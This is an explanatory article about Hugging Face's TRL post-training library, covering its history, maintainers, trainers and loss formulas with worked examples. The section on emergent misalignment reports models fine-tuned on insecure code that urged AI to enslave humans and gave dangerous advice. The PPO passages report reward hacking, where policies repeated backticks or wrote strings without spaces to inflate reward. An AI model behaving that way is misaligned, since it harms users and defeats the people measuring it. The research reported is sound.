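# TRL, Hugging Face's library for post-training language models

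## What TRL is, how it began and who maintains it

TRL is an open-source Python library for post-training language models. It takes a model that has already learned to predict text and trains it further on example answers, preferences between answers, or scores. Hugging Face maintains TRL. The company also hosts open models and datasets and publishes the Transformers library for running models. Leandro von Werra began TRL in March 2020 with one model, OpenAI's GPT-2, and one reinforcement-learning method. Six years later, it had more than 75 methods, according to *TRL v1.0* (2026), Hugging Face's announcement of version 1.0.

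TRL first stood for Transformer Reinforcement Learning. Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation for version 0.7.11 still presented the library as a pipeline with reinforcement learning as its last step. The name has since become Transformers Reinforcement Learning, matching Hugging Face's Transformers library. It is now less accurate, because several of the main trainers involve no reinforcement learning.

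### Post-training and its vocabulary

Developers first pretrain a language model on a large body of general text, from which it learns to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The pretrained model can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is all the training after pretraining. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, traces the term to OpenAI, which brought it into wide use with GPT-4 in 2023. Lambert reproduces estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%.

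In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token. The policy receives a prompt and generates an answer, called the completion. A reward model often scores the completion. This is a second network that has learned from human or AI preferences to turn a completion into a number. The training program adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring completions more likely, then repeats the cycle, often for thousands or millions of batches, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook.

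A loop like this tends to find whatever text the scorer overrates. The usual guard is a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, together with a KL penalty: a cost that grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from the reference model's. (KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.)

Offline methods don't need the loop, because they train on a fixed dataset, such as questions with good answers or pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Online methods train on completions that the policy generates during the run. Online training takes longer because generating text is slow, but it gives the policy feedback on its current mistakes.

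TRL packages each method as a trainer, a Python class that takes a model, a dataset and some settings. The simplest training programs are under ten lines long, and a command-line tool can run the same training without the user writing any code.

### The film-review experiment

Von Werra's first experiment, logged in Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, ran the full online loop on a single P6000 GPU in about two hours. GPT-2 received the first few words of a film review from the IMDB dataset and wrote a continuation. A classifier then scored how positive the result was. It was built on BERT, a language model that reads text rather than writing it, and had been trained to predict sentiment on the same dataset. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) used the score to update GPT-2. Each round covered 256 reviews. GPT-2 got a broad spread of mediocre scores in the first ten rounds,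 and high scores became common later.

The classifier's score was only part of what the policy had to maximize. The full quantity was

return = reward − β × KL

where β sets the price of moving away from the original GPT-2. In practice the program estimates the KL term from the text it has just sampled, by comparing the logarithm of each token's probability under the policy with its logarithm under the reference model. Suppose the original GPT-2 gave the word "wonderful" a probability of 2% at some point in a review, and the trained one gives it 20%. The difference in logarithms is about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 that one word costs 0.23 of reward. The program also moved β during the run to hold the divergence near a preset target.

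Even in this small experiment, PPO caused several problems by exploiting quirks in the Transformers library's text-generation code, according to the log. Plots of token probabilities helped to track them down. Weights & Biases' *An Example of Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, a later version of the log, adds that the PPO update took most of the time, followed by text generation.

TRL's design came from OpenAI. Von Werra wrote that the PPO code largely followed the structure in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), according to the PyPI page for version 0.0.2, *Welcome to Transformer Reinforcement Learning (trl)*. Ziegler and colleagues had also trained a language model to continue text with positive sentiment, but their reward model learned from human judges' comparisons of completions. About 5,000 comparisons were enough for good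 results on style. Von Werra used a ready-made classifier instead of human judges, which is largely why the experiment fitted into an afternoon. However, the classifier's reward measured only how cheerful the writing was. Human judges had not fully solved that problem either. In the summarization experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, models trained on 60,000 comparisons copied whole sentences from the source, and the judges rated them very highly, possibly because they were relying on simple rules of thumb.

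Since 2020, TRL has let users choose where the reward comes from. The first PPO trainer needed only a prompt, a completion and a numerical reward, which could come from a person, a model or a formula. The current trainer for GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, likewise accepts an ordinary function that checks whether a mathematical answer is right.

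### From a personal repository to version 1.19

Von Werra created the repository on 27 March 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, and first kept it under his own GitHub account. It probably moved to Hugging Face's account in 2022, because an early citation with the key "vonwerra2022trl" already gives the company's address, and the company hosts the documentation from version 0.1.1. The blog posts in the TRL documentation begin on 9 December 2022 with an introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback. A guide to tuning a 20-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB consumer graphics card followed in March 2023, and one on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, in August 2023. Open-R1, a project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1 in the open, followed in January 2025. Hugging Face released version 1.0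 on 31 March 2026, and the Python package index carried version 1.19.0 by 3 December, which is more than two numbered releases a month.

The list of authors in TRL's citation has grown from seven names to twelve. Besides von Werra, the early citation, *TRL* (von Werra, Belkada and colleagues, 2020), names Edward Beeching, Younes Belkada, Shengyi Huang, Nathan Lambert, Tristan Thrush and Lewis Tunstall. Around version 1.0, the citation in Hugging Face's *TRL* repository also included Kashif Rasul and Quentin Gallouédec. Hugging Face's *TRL* package page for version 1.19.0 adds Amine Dirhoussi, Albert Villanova del Moral and Sergio Paniego Blanco. The list still credits all seven original authors, so it is a poor guide to who works on the library today.

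Lambert, still sixth in TRL's citation, is the clearest case of someone listed there who has moved to other organizations. According to the profile *Nathan Lambert* from MATS, a research-training program, he helped build a team at Hugging Face for research on human feedback and later led post-training at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). He announced his departure from Ai2 in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, and in November 2026 he was executive director of Trillium Labs. For Belkada, Beeching, Thrush and Huang, being listed in the citation is not evidence that they currently work on TRL.

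PyCon DE's *Leandro von Werra*, a speaker biography from 2025, lists him as Hugging Face's head of research, which suggests that he no longer maintains TRL day to day. His Hugging Face profile, *Leandro von Werra*, still showed the affiliation in June 2026. The company's member page listed Tunstall and Villanova del Moral in May 2026.

Gallouédec looks like the current lead. Under the name qgallouedec, he announced version 1.0 and most of the releases of the following two months. He also co-wrote *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026), a September post about new features in version 1.14, with Dirhoussi, Rasul and Paniego. Rasul was still publishing on model training for Hugging Face in late November, as co-author of *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026). In the public record, these four are the people most closely tied to TRL in the second half of 2026.

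### Stable and experimental code

Version 1.0 changed what the maintainers promise more than it changed the code. They had spread the disruptive changes over the 0.x releases, so upgrading from the last of those took little work. By Hugging Face's own account, the promise was overdue because other projects had already built on TRL's trainers, and a renamed argument or new default could immediately break those projects.

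The library now has a stable tier and an experimental tier in one package. Stable code follows semantic versioning, a convention under which only a new major version (such as 2.0) may break programs that worked before. According to Hugging Face's *Experimental* documentation, the maintainers may change or remove experimental code in any release without warning, and they don't promise to fix its bugs promptly. Users import this code from `trl.experimental`. The maintainers chose this arrangement because new methods appear faster than anyone can test them. The library would fall behind within months if they waited for proof, but adding every new method directly to the stable tier would break other people's programs whenever one didn't work out.

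A new method starts in its developer's own copy of the code, enters the experimental tier when it is ready for early users, and gains tests and documentation there. Promotion then depends on how much people use it relative to how much work it takes to maintain. The maintainers can make a method easier to maintain, as they did with KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. In the spring of 2026 they rewrote its trainer piece by piece to match the one for DPO, with 12 changes in version 1.3 alone, and qgallouedec wrote that promotion was within reach. KTO was still experimental in the June documentation, but in version 1.19.0 users import it from the main package.

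At least eight trainers are stable as of that version:

| Trainer | What it trains on | Stable since |
|---|---|---|
| SFTTrainer | example answers to imitate | version 1.0 |
| RewardTrainer | preference pairs, to produce a reward model | version 1.0 |
| DPOTrainer | preference pairs, with no reward model | version 1.0 |
| GRPOTrainer | groups of the policy's own completions, with scores | version 1.0 |
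| RLOOTrainer | the same, with a slightly different calculation | version 1.0 |
| KTOTrainer | single answers marked desirable or undesirable | second half of 2026 |
| DistillationTrainer | a larger "teacher" model's token probabilities | August 2026 |
| AsyncGRPOTrainer | as GRPOTrainer, but generating and training at the same time | late 2026 |

Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation from July 2026 lists the class under `trl.experimental.ppo`, and the package page for version 1.19.0 doesn't mention moving it out of experimental. PPO, the method von Werra wrote the library for, therefore appears to be among those the maintainers may now drop without notice.

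### Why the maintainers copy code

TRL's maintainers mostly choose to repeat code across trainers rather than have them inherit it from a parent class, the textbook remedy for duplication. DPO and KTO both train on fixed data, yet they share no common "offline trainer" class, and each keeps its own code for arranging data into batches. Large parts of the RLOO and GRPO trainers are the same almost line for line.

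Their argument rests on how often post-training methods have changed. With PPO, a learned reward model seemed to be a permanent part of post-training. DPO removed it. Then GRPO and similar methods brought scoring back, often using a simple program that checks an answer instead of a learned model. A parent class designed around the reward model of 2020 would not have fit either change. Lambert's view that the typical post-training recipe changed more in the past year than in the three years before it supports their premise.

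The maintainers also cite a failure of their own, a general "Judge" class they wrote early on to unify the different ways of evaluating a model's output. Hardly anyone used it, because it did not match how people ran evaluations and it put an extra layer between the user and the evaluation code. At version 1.0 it was still in the repository, mostly as a leftover. Hugging Face now thinks the separate evaluators would have served users better without it. This is a single example, chosen by the maintainers. It shows that a badly fitting abstraction is a burden, which few programmers would dispute. It does not show whether copying code is less of a burden than an abstraction that fits, and the history of the reward model is better evidence for that.

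A bug in copied code has to be fixed in every copy. The maintainers say this is manageable as long as the copies stay nearly identical, so that someone who has read one trainer can find their way around the next. Keeping them that way takes work, and some of the KTO changes would have been unnecessary with a shared parent class. But the maintainers can rebuild one trainer without touching the others, which seems a reasonable trade in a library where methods come and go so quickly.

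They apply the same thinking to users. Hugging Face's *Async Distillation* documentation covers a deliberately minimal trainer and advises users who need a missing feature to copy the repository and adapt the code.

### How widely people use it

When Hugging Face released version 1.0, it reported that TRL was being downloaded 3 million times a month, and qgallouedec said that over 130,000 publicly shared models had been trained with it. Unsloth and Axolotl, two fine-tuning tools with thousands of users between them, build directly on TRL's trainers, so many people use TRL through these tools without having chosen it.

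The download figure counts files fetched, not people. A company whose automated tests reinstall TRL after every code change can add hundreds of downloads a week, while a laboratory that works from a private copy may add none. Downloads also track other signs of interest only loosely. In Hugging Face's own comparison with other libraries, LLaMA-Factory, a rival fine-tuning tool, had 69,000 stars on GitHub (a star is a user's bookmark or mark of approval) and 25,600 downloads a month, while TRL had 17,800 stars and 3 million downloads a month. The count of public models is more reliable because each model can be inspected, but it leaves out the models that companies keep private. Hugging Face acknowledges that most deployments are private and that it can see few of the programs that depend on the library.

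## Training on fixed data, from supervised fine-tuning to DPO

Post-training usually begins with a fixed dataset. A developer first uses SFTTrainer to train the model to imitate good answers, and then often trains it on comparisons between better and worse answers. The developer can use the comparisons to train a separate reward model with RewardTrainer, or to train the language model itself with DPOTrainer or a similar trainer.

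### Learning from example answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. For a text of T tokens, the loss in Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation is

loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token at 50% costs 0.69, and one at 1% costs 4.6. Training lowers the total by moving probability towards the tokens in the examples.

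Before a model can train on a conversation, a chat template has to convert it into one string of text, with markers that show each speaker's role and where each turn ends. Most models come with a template, and TRL applies it automatically, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. For a model that has only been pretrained, the user can borrow a template from another model. The end-of-turn marker must match the token at which the model stops generating, or the model may not stop where it should.

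A model that will answer questions gains little from learning to predict what users ask. SFTTrainer can exclude tokens from the loss by giving them the label −100, though they still serve as context. The default depends on the data format. If each example has separate prompt and completion fields, TRL computes the loss only on the completion. If each example is a list of messages, TRL computes it on every token, including those in user messages. Setting `assistant_only_loss=True` limits the loss to the assistant's tokens, but this requires a chat template with extra markers around the assistant's text. Most published templates lack these markers, so TRL substitutes its own version for known model families, such as Qwen3.

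Examples also vary in length, but a GPU processes a batch as rows of equal length, so short examples need filler. Packing reduces the waste by putting several examples in one row. With rows of 512 tokens, examples of 300, 250, 200 and 150 tokens fit into two rows instead of four. TRL places the longest examples first and puts each later one in the row where it leaves the least empty space. Packing is off by default and needs FlashAttention (a fast attention program) or one of its variants.

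Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* describes three ways to handle an example that is longer than a row. The default discards the excess, and a second option splits the example and keeps every piece. The third joins the dataset into one stream and cuts it at fixed intervals. This leaves almost no padding, but it cuts many examples in the middle and can put unrelated ones in the same row, which hurts the trained model's performance.

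### The gradient-accumulation error

Each TRL trainer is a light wrapper around the general trainer in the Transformers library, so it inherits that trainer's bugs. In October 2024 Daniel Han of Unsloth drew attention to a bug in gradient accumulation, a standard way to simulate a large batch on a small GPU. The program processes several small batches in turn and adds up their gradients (the directions in which to change the weights) before updating the model. The result should match that of one large batch, but the bug made it differ.

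The trainer averaged the loss within each small batch and then averaged those averages. If one small batch has 100 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0 and another has 900 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0, the correct mean over all 1,000 tokens is 1.1, but the trainer computed 1.5 because it weighted the two batches equally. The error disappears when all the batches contain the same number of counted tokens, so it mattered most for data of uneven length. Hugging Face published a fix within days and described it in *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024). The trainer now counts the tokens across all the small batches first, then divides their summed loss by that count.

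### The chunked loss

To compute the loss, the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary at every position in the text. Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of about 151,000 tokens, so a text of 16,000 tokens needs a table of about 2.4 billion numbers, or nearly 10 GB at four bytes each. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, needs a table of the same size.

TRL 1.4, released in the spring of 2026, added a way to avoid building the whole table. It drops the positions that don't count towards the loss, then processes the rest 256 at a time. For each batch of positions, it computes the scores, adds their loss to the total and discards the scores, recomputing them during the backward pass. This is mathematically equivalent to the old method. In qgallouedec's measurements on eight H100 GPUs, peak memory for Qwen3-14B at 16,000 tokens fell from 58.9 to 38.9 GB per GPU, a saving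 about the size of the two tables together. Qwen3-32B at 8,000 tokens, which had previously run out of memory, fitted in 71.2 GB. Training was as fast as before or slightly faster.

The before-and-after figures in the release post show a drop of about a third, although the post advertised savings of "up to 14×". Hugging Face's memory guide gives a typical saving of 30%, rising to 50% for a small model with a large vocabulary. The change matters most for long texts. On one 80 GB card, it raised the maximum text length for training Qwen3-4B from 32,000 to 160,000 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Training Beyond 1M Tokens*.

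The chunked loss was optional at first and had become the default by version 1.12. The memory guide lists LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights) and vision models as incompatible with it, but the release post lists both as supported. The SFT documentation for version 1.12 lists only the Liger kernel, a separate set of memory-saving GPU programs, as incompatible.

### Turning preferences into a score

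People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. RewardTrainer uses such choices to train a reward model. It replaces a language model's output layer with one that produces a single number for a prompt and completion instead of next-token probabilities.

The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. As Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* sets it out, the probability that people prefer answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ depends on the difference between their scores r:

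P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x is the prompt, and σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number z into a probability. If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the model assigns the human choice a probability of 82%, and the loss is 0.20.

Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same result. A score therefore has no absolute meaning, and comparing scores from two separately trained reward models is pointless. An optional term, with a recommended weight of 0.01, keeps the scores centred near zero. The formula also cannot represent ties, so the code in Hugging Face's example, which uses 55,000 human comparisons of chatbots, removes them before training.

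### DPO and the missing reward model

Direct Preference Optimization takes the same pairs and trains the policy on them directly. The loss in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* is

loss = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and β is a positive number, often 0.1. This is the reward model's loss with one substitution. In place of a learned score, it uses β times the change in an answer's log-probability since training began.

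Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues justified the substitution in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible policy has a known formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, it is the reference model with each answer made more or less probable according to its reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the formula can be turned round to express the reward through the policy:

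r(x, y) = β log π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x), which is the same for both answers, cancels. The remaining expression contains only probabilities from the policy and the reference model, and fitting it to the preferences trains the policy in one step.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin (the whole quantity inside σ) is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose that after some training the chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 2 and the rejected answer's has fallen by 3. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.622, so the loss has fallen to 0.474.

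Changes of −1 and −6 would give the same margin and loss, even though the chosen answer had become less likely. According to Hugging Face, DPO usually widens the margin by lowering the rejected answer's log-probability rather than raising the chosen one's. The training log records both log-probabilities, so a user can watch for this, and can counter it by adding the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answers.

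Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and did at least as well on summarization and single-turn dialogue. DPO's main weakness is that it trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. These often come from other models, so the policy learns to avoid mistakes it may never make.

### The variants

DPOTrainer has 15 settings for the loss, most of them from papers that change one part of the formula. Methods that differ more have their own trainers. The table lists five of the best-known variants, with their status according to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*.

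| Method | What it changes | Data | TRL version |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | aims for a fixed gap between the answers, not an ever larger one | pairs | stable, in DPOTrainer |
| KTO | judges each answer on its own | single answers marked good or bad | stable, KTOTrainer |
| ORPO | adds a preference term to SFT and drops the reference model | pairs | experimental, ORPOTrainer |
| SimPO | scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, with a target margin and no reference model | pairs | experimental, in CPOTrainer |
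| APO | specifies whether the chosen answer should become more or less likely | pairs; one form also takes single answers | stable, in DPOTrainer and KTOTrainer |

IPO addresses a weakness in the Bradley–Terry formula. If annotators always prefer one answer to another, the formula can match their preferences only with an infinite difference in reward. DPO then keeps widening the gap between the two answers, and the KL penalty stops restraining the model. IPO instead penalizes the squared distance between the gap in log-probability changes and a target of 1/(2β). At β = 0.1 the target is 5, the same as the gap in the example above, so IPO would stop widening the gap there, while DPO would continue.

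KTO makes the larger change to the data, replacing pairs with single answers labelled good or bad. This suits a company with a thumbs-up button, which has plenty of single judgements and few pairs. The method compares an answer's log-probability change with an estimate of how far the policy has drifted overall, and rewards good answers for being above that level and bad ones for being below it. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* makes this estimate by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch, so a batch of one won't work, and Hugging Face advises at least four. Users can weight the two labels differently if one is much more common. Its inventors reported that KTO matched or beat methods trained on pairs, on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters.

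APO has two forms, and the choice between them depends on whether the chosen answers are better than what the model writes now. If they are, `apo_zero` makes them more likely. If the model's own answers are already better, training it to copy the chosen ones would make it worse, so `apo_down` lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answer, but lowers the rejected one more.

### Zephyr-7B

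Hugging Face's chat assistant Zephyr did more than any other model to establish DPO in open post-training. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used TRL to train it from Mistral 7B, an open pretrained model, without collecting any human judgements. Seven of the Zephyr paper's authors also appear in TRL's citation.

For the SFT stage they cut UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo, to about 200,000. They corrected faulty capitalization and removed conversations in which the assistant gave unhelpful replies, such as disclaimers about having no personal opinions. For the preference stage they used UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, written by various models and scored by GPT-4. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, instead of always using the worst,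 to keep the pairs varied and make the task harder.

The final model went through one epoch (one pass over the data) of SFT and three epochs of DPO with β at 0.1. A typical run took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, against 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with human feedback. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 7.94. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with a fixed set of answers, Zephyr won 90.6% of the time and the Llama model 92.7%.

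The ablations, in which the researchers left out or replaced one stage at a time, are more informative than the headline score:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the chosen answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

DPO needed a model that could already hold a conversation. Training the model to imitate the chosen answers made it worse, so DPO's gain came from contrasting them with the rejected ones. After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked almost all its training pairs correctly, which is normally a sign of overfitting, yet more epochs still improved its chat scores.

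Both tests used GPT-4 as the judge, and GPT-4 had also supplied the preferences used in training. Part of the gain may therefore be a closer match to the answers GPT-4 favors. Zephyr lagged behind larger models in mathematics and coding, and its training did not address safety.

Hugging Face published the recipe in November 2023 in the alignment-handbook, a repository of training scripts and settings built on TRL. One version was for a machine with eight 80 GB GPUs, and another used LoRA adapters to run on a single consumer GPU. Anyone could change the data or the loss and repeat the whole process, which was possible with few chat models at the time.

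### SmolLM3

SmolLM3, which Hugging Face released in July 2025, followed the same order of stages with much more preparation. It has 3 billion parameters and can either answer directly or reason at length first. *SmolLM3* (Bakouch, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2025) describes an extra stage before SFT, in which the model trained on 35 billion tokens of worked reasoning for four epochs. The SFT data held 1.8 billion tokens, of which 0.8 billion included reasoning. The team excluded user messages and tool call results from the loss, and packed the examples with the best-fit method.

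For the preference stage, they chose APO, which they found more stable than plain DPO. Tülu 3, Ai2's open post-training recipe, provided preference pairs for direct answers. No comparable set existed for reasoning, so the team made one, with chosen answers from Qwen3-32B and rejected answers from Qwen3-0.6B. This is far cheaper than having GPT-4 score four answers to every prompt, but it relies on the larger model's answer nearly always being better.

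Preference training improved most results, but the team then found that the model had become worse at handling long texts. They traced much of the loss to the earlier reasoning stage, and the preference data, limited to 24,000 tokens, did not reverse it. They recovered the lost skill without more training by averaging the weights of a blend of APO checkpoints (90%) and an earlier checkpoint that handled long texts well (10%). With reasoning switched on, the resulting model, which was the one released, solved 36.7% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% with reasoning off. The alignment-handbook now includes this recipe too.

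### Emergent misalignment

Alignment researchers use SFTTrainer to study how a small dataset can change a model's behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. They trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. For the open models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, their published code uses TRL's SFTTrainer through Unsloth to train LoRA adapters.

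The models then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. On eight selected open-ended questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o did so about 20% of the time, while the original never did. Some answers called for AI to enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. Among the open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct showed the effect most clearly, though less often than GPT-4o.

Two control datasets narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code produced no such change, so coding data alone was not responsible. In the other control, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer-security class, and that model also stayed aligned. Training used the same kind of next-token loss on both insecure-code datasets, which differed only in the stated reason for writing the code.

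## Training on the model's own answers, from PPO to GRPO

TRL's online trainers all repeat the loop of generating, scoring and updating. Before each update, the trainer converts the scores into advantages. An advantage is how much better a completion scored than some baseline. In the simplest method, called REINFORCE, the update is

change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(y|x)

where A is the advantage and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction that raises the completion's log-probability fastest. A positive advantage makes the completion more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

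The method would work without a baseline, but it would learn slowly. If every score lies between 8 and 10, training pushes the probability of every completion upwards, and the good ones gain only because they are pushed slightly harder. PPO, RLOO and GRPO differ mainly in how they compute the baseline.

### PPO and its four models

PPO gets its baseline from a value model, which trains alongside the policy and predicts the final reward at each token. A token has a positive advantage if the result was better than the value model predicted. The reward model's score applies to the last token, and each token also has its own share of the KL penalty, as in von Werra's GPT-2 experiment.

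Generating text is slow, so PPO goes over each batch several times (four by default in TRL). The policy meanwhile moves away from the version that wrote the completions, and PPO limits how much it can gain by doing so. For each token it maximizes

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ), where ρ = π(token) / π_old(token)

π_old is the policy that generated the batch, and ε is usually 0.2. Suppose π_old gave a token a probability of 10% and the token has a positive advantage. Raising the probability to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective only until it reaches 8%.

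This requires four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. The policy and the value model take up the most memory because training also has to store their gradients and the optimizer's running averages.

Hugging Face's StackLLaMA tutorial of April 2023 used TRL to take Meta's LLaMA 7B through the full training sequence on questions and answers from Stack Exchange. The team fine-tuned the model on the answers, trained a reward model on pairs of answers ranked by users' votes, and then ran PPO. The reward model picked the higher-ranked answer 67% of the time. In some runs the reward suddenly jumped because the policy was repeating the backticks that mark a block of code. Answers with code tended to get more votes, so the reward model had learned to score the backticks themselves highly. The estimated KL divergence also sometimes fell below zero, which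 a true divergence cannot do, and this turned the penalty into a bonus. It happens when generation settings, such as a minimum length, make the sampled text differ from what the policy would otherwise write.

Much of PPO's difficulty lies in details like these. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) listed more than 20 of them in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, while reproducing OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open pretrained models. Three of the paper's authors are also named in TRL's citation.

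The reward model learns to score a text only at its end-of-text token, and its output at any other token is meaningless and almost always negative. A summary that reaches the length limit without ending therefore has no valid score, so the program gives it −1, which also teaches the policy to finish in time. Many programs also use the end-of-text token to fill empty space in a batch. Supervised fine-tuning then ignores the token at the end of the text as well as in the filler, and the model may never learn to stop.

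Another is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. With dropout on, the same text gets a different probability each time the model scores it, so the ratio ρ differs from 1 even before the policy has changed. The KL estimate also becomes unreliable, so Huang and colleagues turned dropout off.

They also tested reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. Whitening made the summaries shorter and lowered their win rate, but it had little effect on the win rate among summaries of the same length. Much of the drop may therefore come from a bias toward longer summaries in GPT-3.5, which judged them.

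In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, summaries from the best 6.9B model beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. PPO also beat supervised fine-tuning at every summary length. But two of the four 1B runs won less than 20% of their comparisons, although they had earned more reward than the other runs even after the KL penalty. Their policies had started to write long strings of words without spaces. Their KL divergence had reached about 50 and 85, but at β = 0.05 the penalty subtracted only about 2.5 and 4.25 points of reward. The 1B reward model's choices also matched GPT-3.5's on only about 40% of preference pairs, compared with 77% for the 6.9B reward model.

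### RLOO and GRPO

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) need no value model. The policy writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, and the group supplies the baseline. The advantage of answer i, with reward rᵢ, is

RLOO: Aᵢ = rᵢ − (mean reward of the other G − 1 answers)

GRPO: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation over the whole group. Suppose the policy answers a mathematics question eight times, and two answers are right (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0). Under RLOO, a right answer is compared with seven others, of which one is right, so its advantage is 1 − 1/7 = 0.857. A wrong answer gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.286. Under GRPO, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.463, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.

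Both GRPO figures are 1.89 times the RLOO ones. Within any group the two methods differ only by such a factor, because RLOO's formula simplifies to G/(G − 1) × (rᵢ − mean(r)). The factor changes from one question to the next, however:

| Right answers out of 8 | RLOO, right / wrong | GRPO, right / wrong | GRPO ÷ RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 / −0.14 | 2.47 / −0.35 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 0.86 / −0.29 | 1.62 / −0.54 | 1.89 |
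| 4 | 0.57 / −0.57 | 0.94 / −0.94 | 1.64 |
| 8 | 0 / – | 0 / – | – |

These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 and is the default in PyTorch, the framework TRL runs on. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation for version 1.6 writes only "std", without specifying the divisor. Dividing by G would give +1.73 and −0.58 in the example.

GRPO gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right, because it divides by the standard deviation of each question's rewards. Users can switch this division off, but the size of each update then depends on the scale of the rewards. They can also divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which scales all its questions by the same amount.

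When every answer in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. The computing time spent on those answers is wasted, whether the question was too easy or too hard. TRL logs the share of such groups, so a user can tell when the questions no longer suit the policy.

Dropping the value model saves a lot of memory. In *Putting RL Back in RLHF*, a Hugging Face post from June 2024, Huang and Arash Ahmadian reported that RLOO used 50–70% less GPU memory than PPO, depending on the model's size. It ran twice as fast with a 1B model and up to three times as fast with a 6.9B model. Its win rates on the Reddit summaries were about as good as PPO's.

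### GRPO after DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's researchers introduced GRPO in a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, but it became central to open post-training only after the company released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. R1's predecessor, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, starting from a pretrained model. Its reward came from simple rules that checked whether the answer was right and in the required format. Hugging Face's index of papers TRL implements now begins with GRPO and includes more than a dozen refinements of it.

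Running GRPO with a rule-based reward takes far fewer computing resources than PPO. GRPO removes the value model, and the rule-based reward removes the reward model. Setting the KL penalty to zero also removes the reference model, so only the policy remains of PPO's four models.

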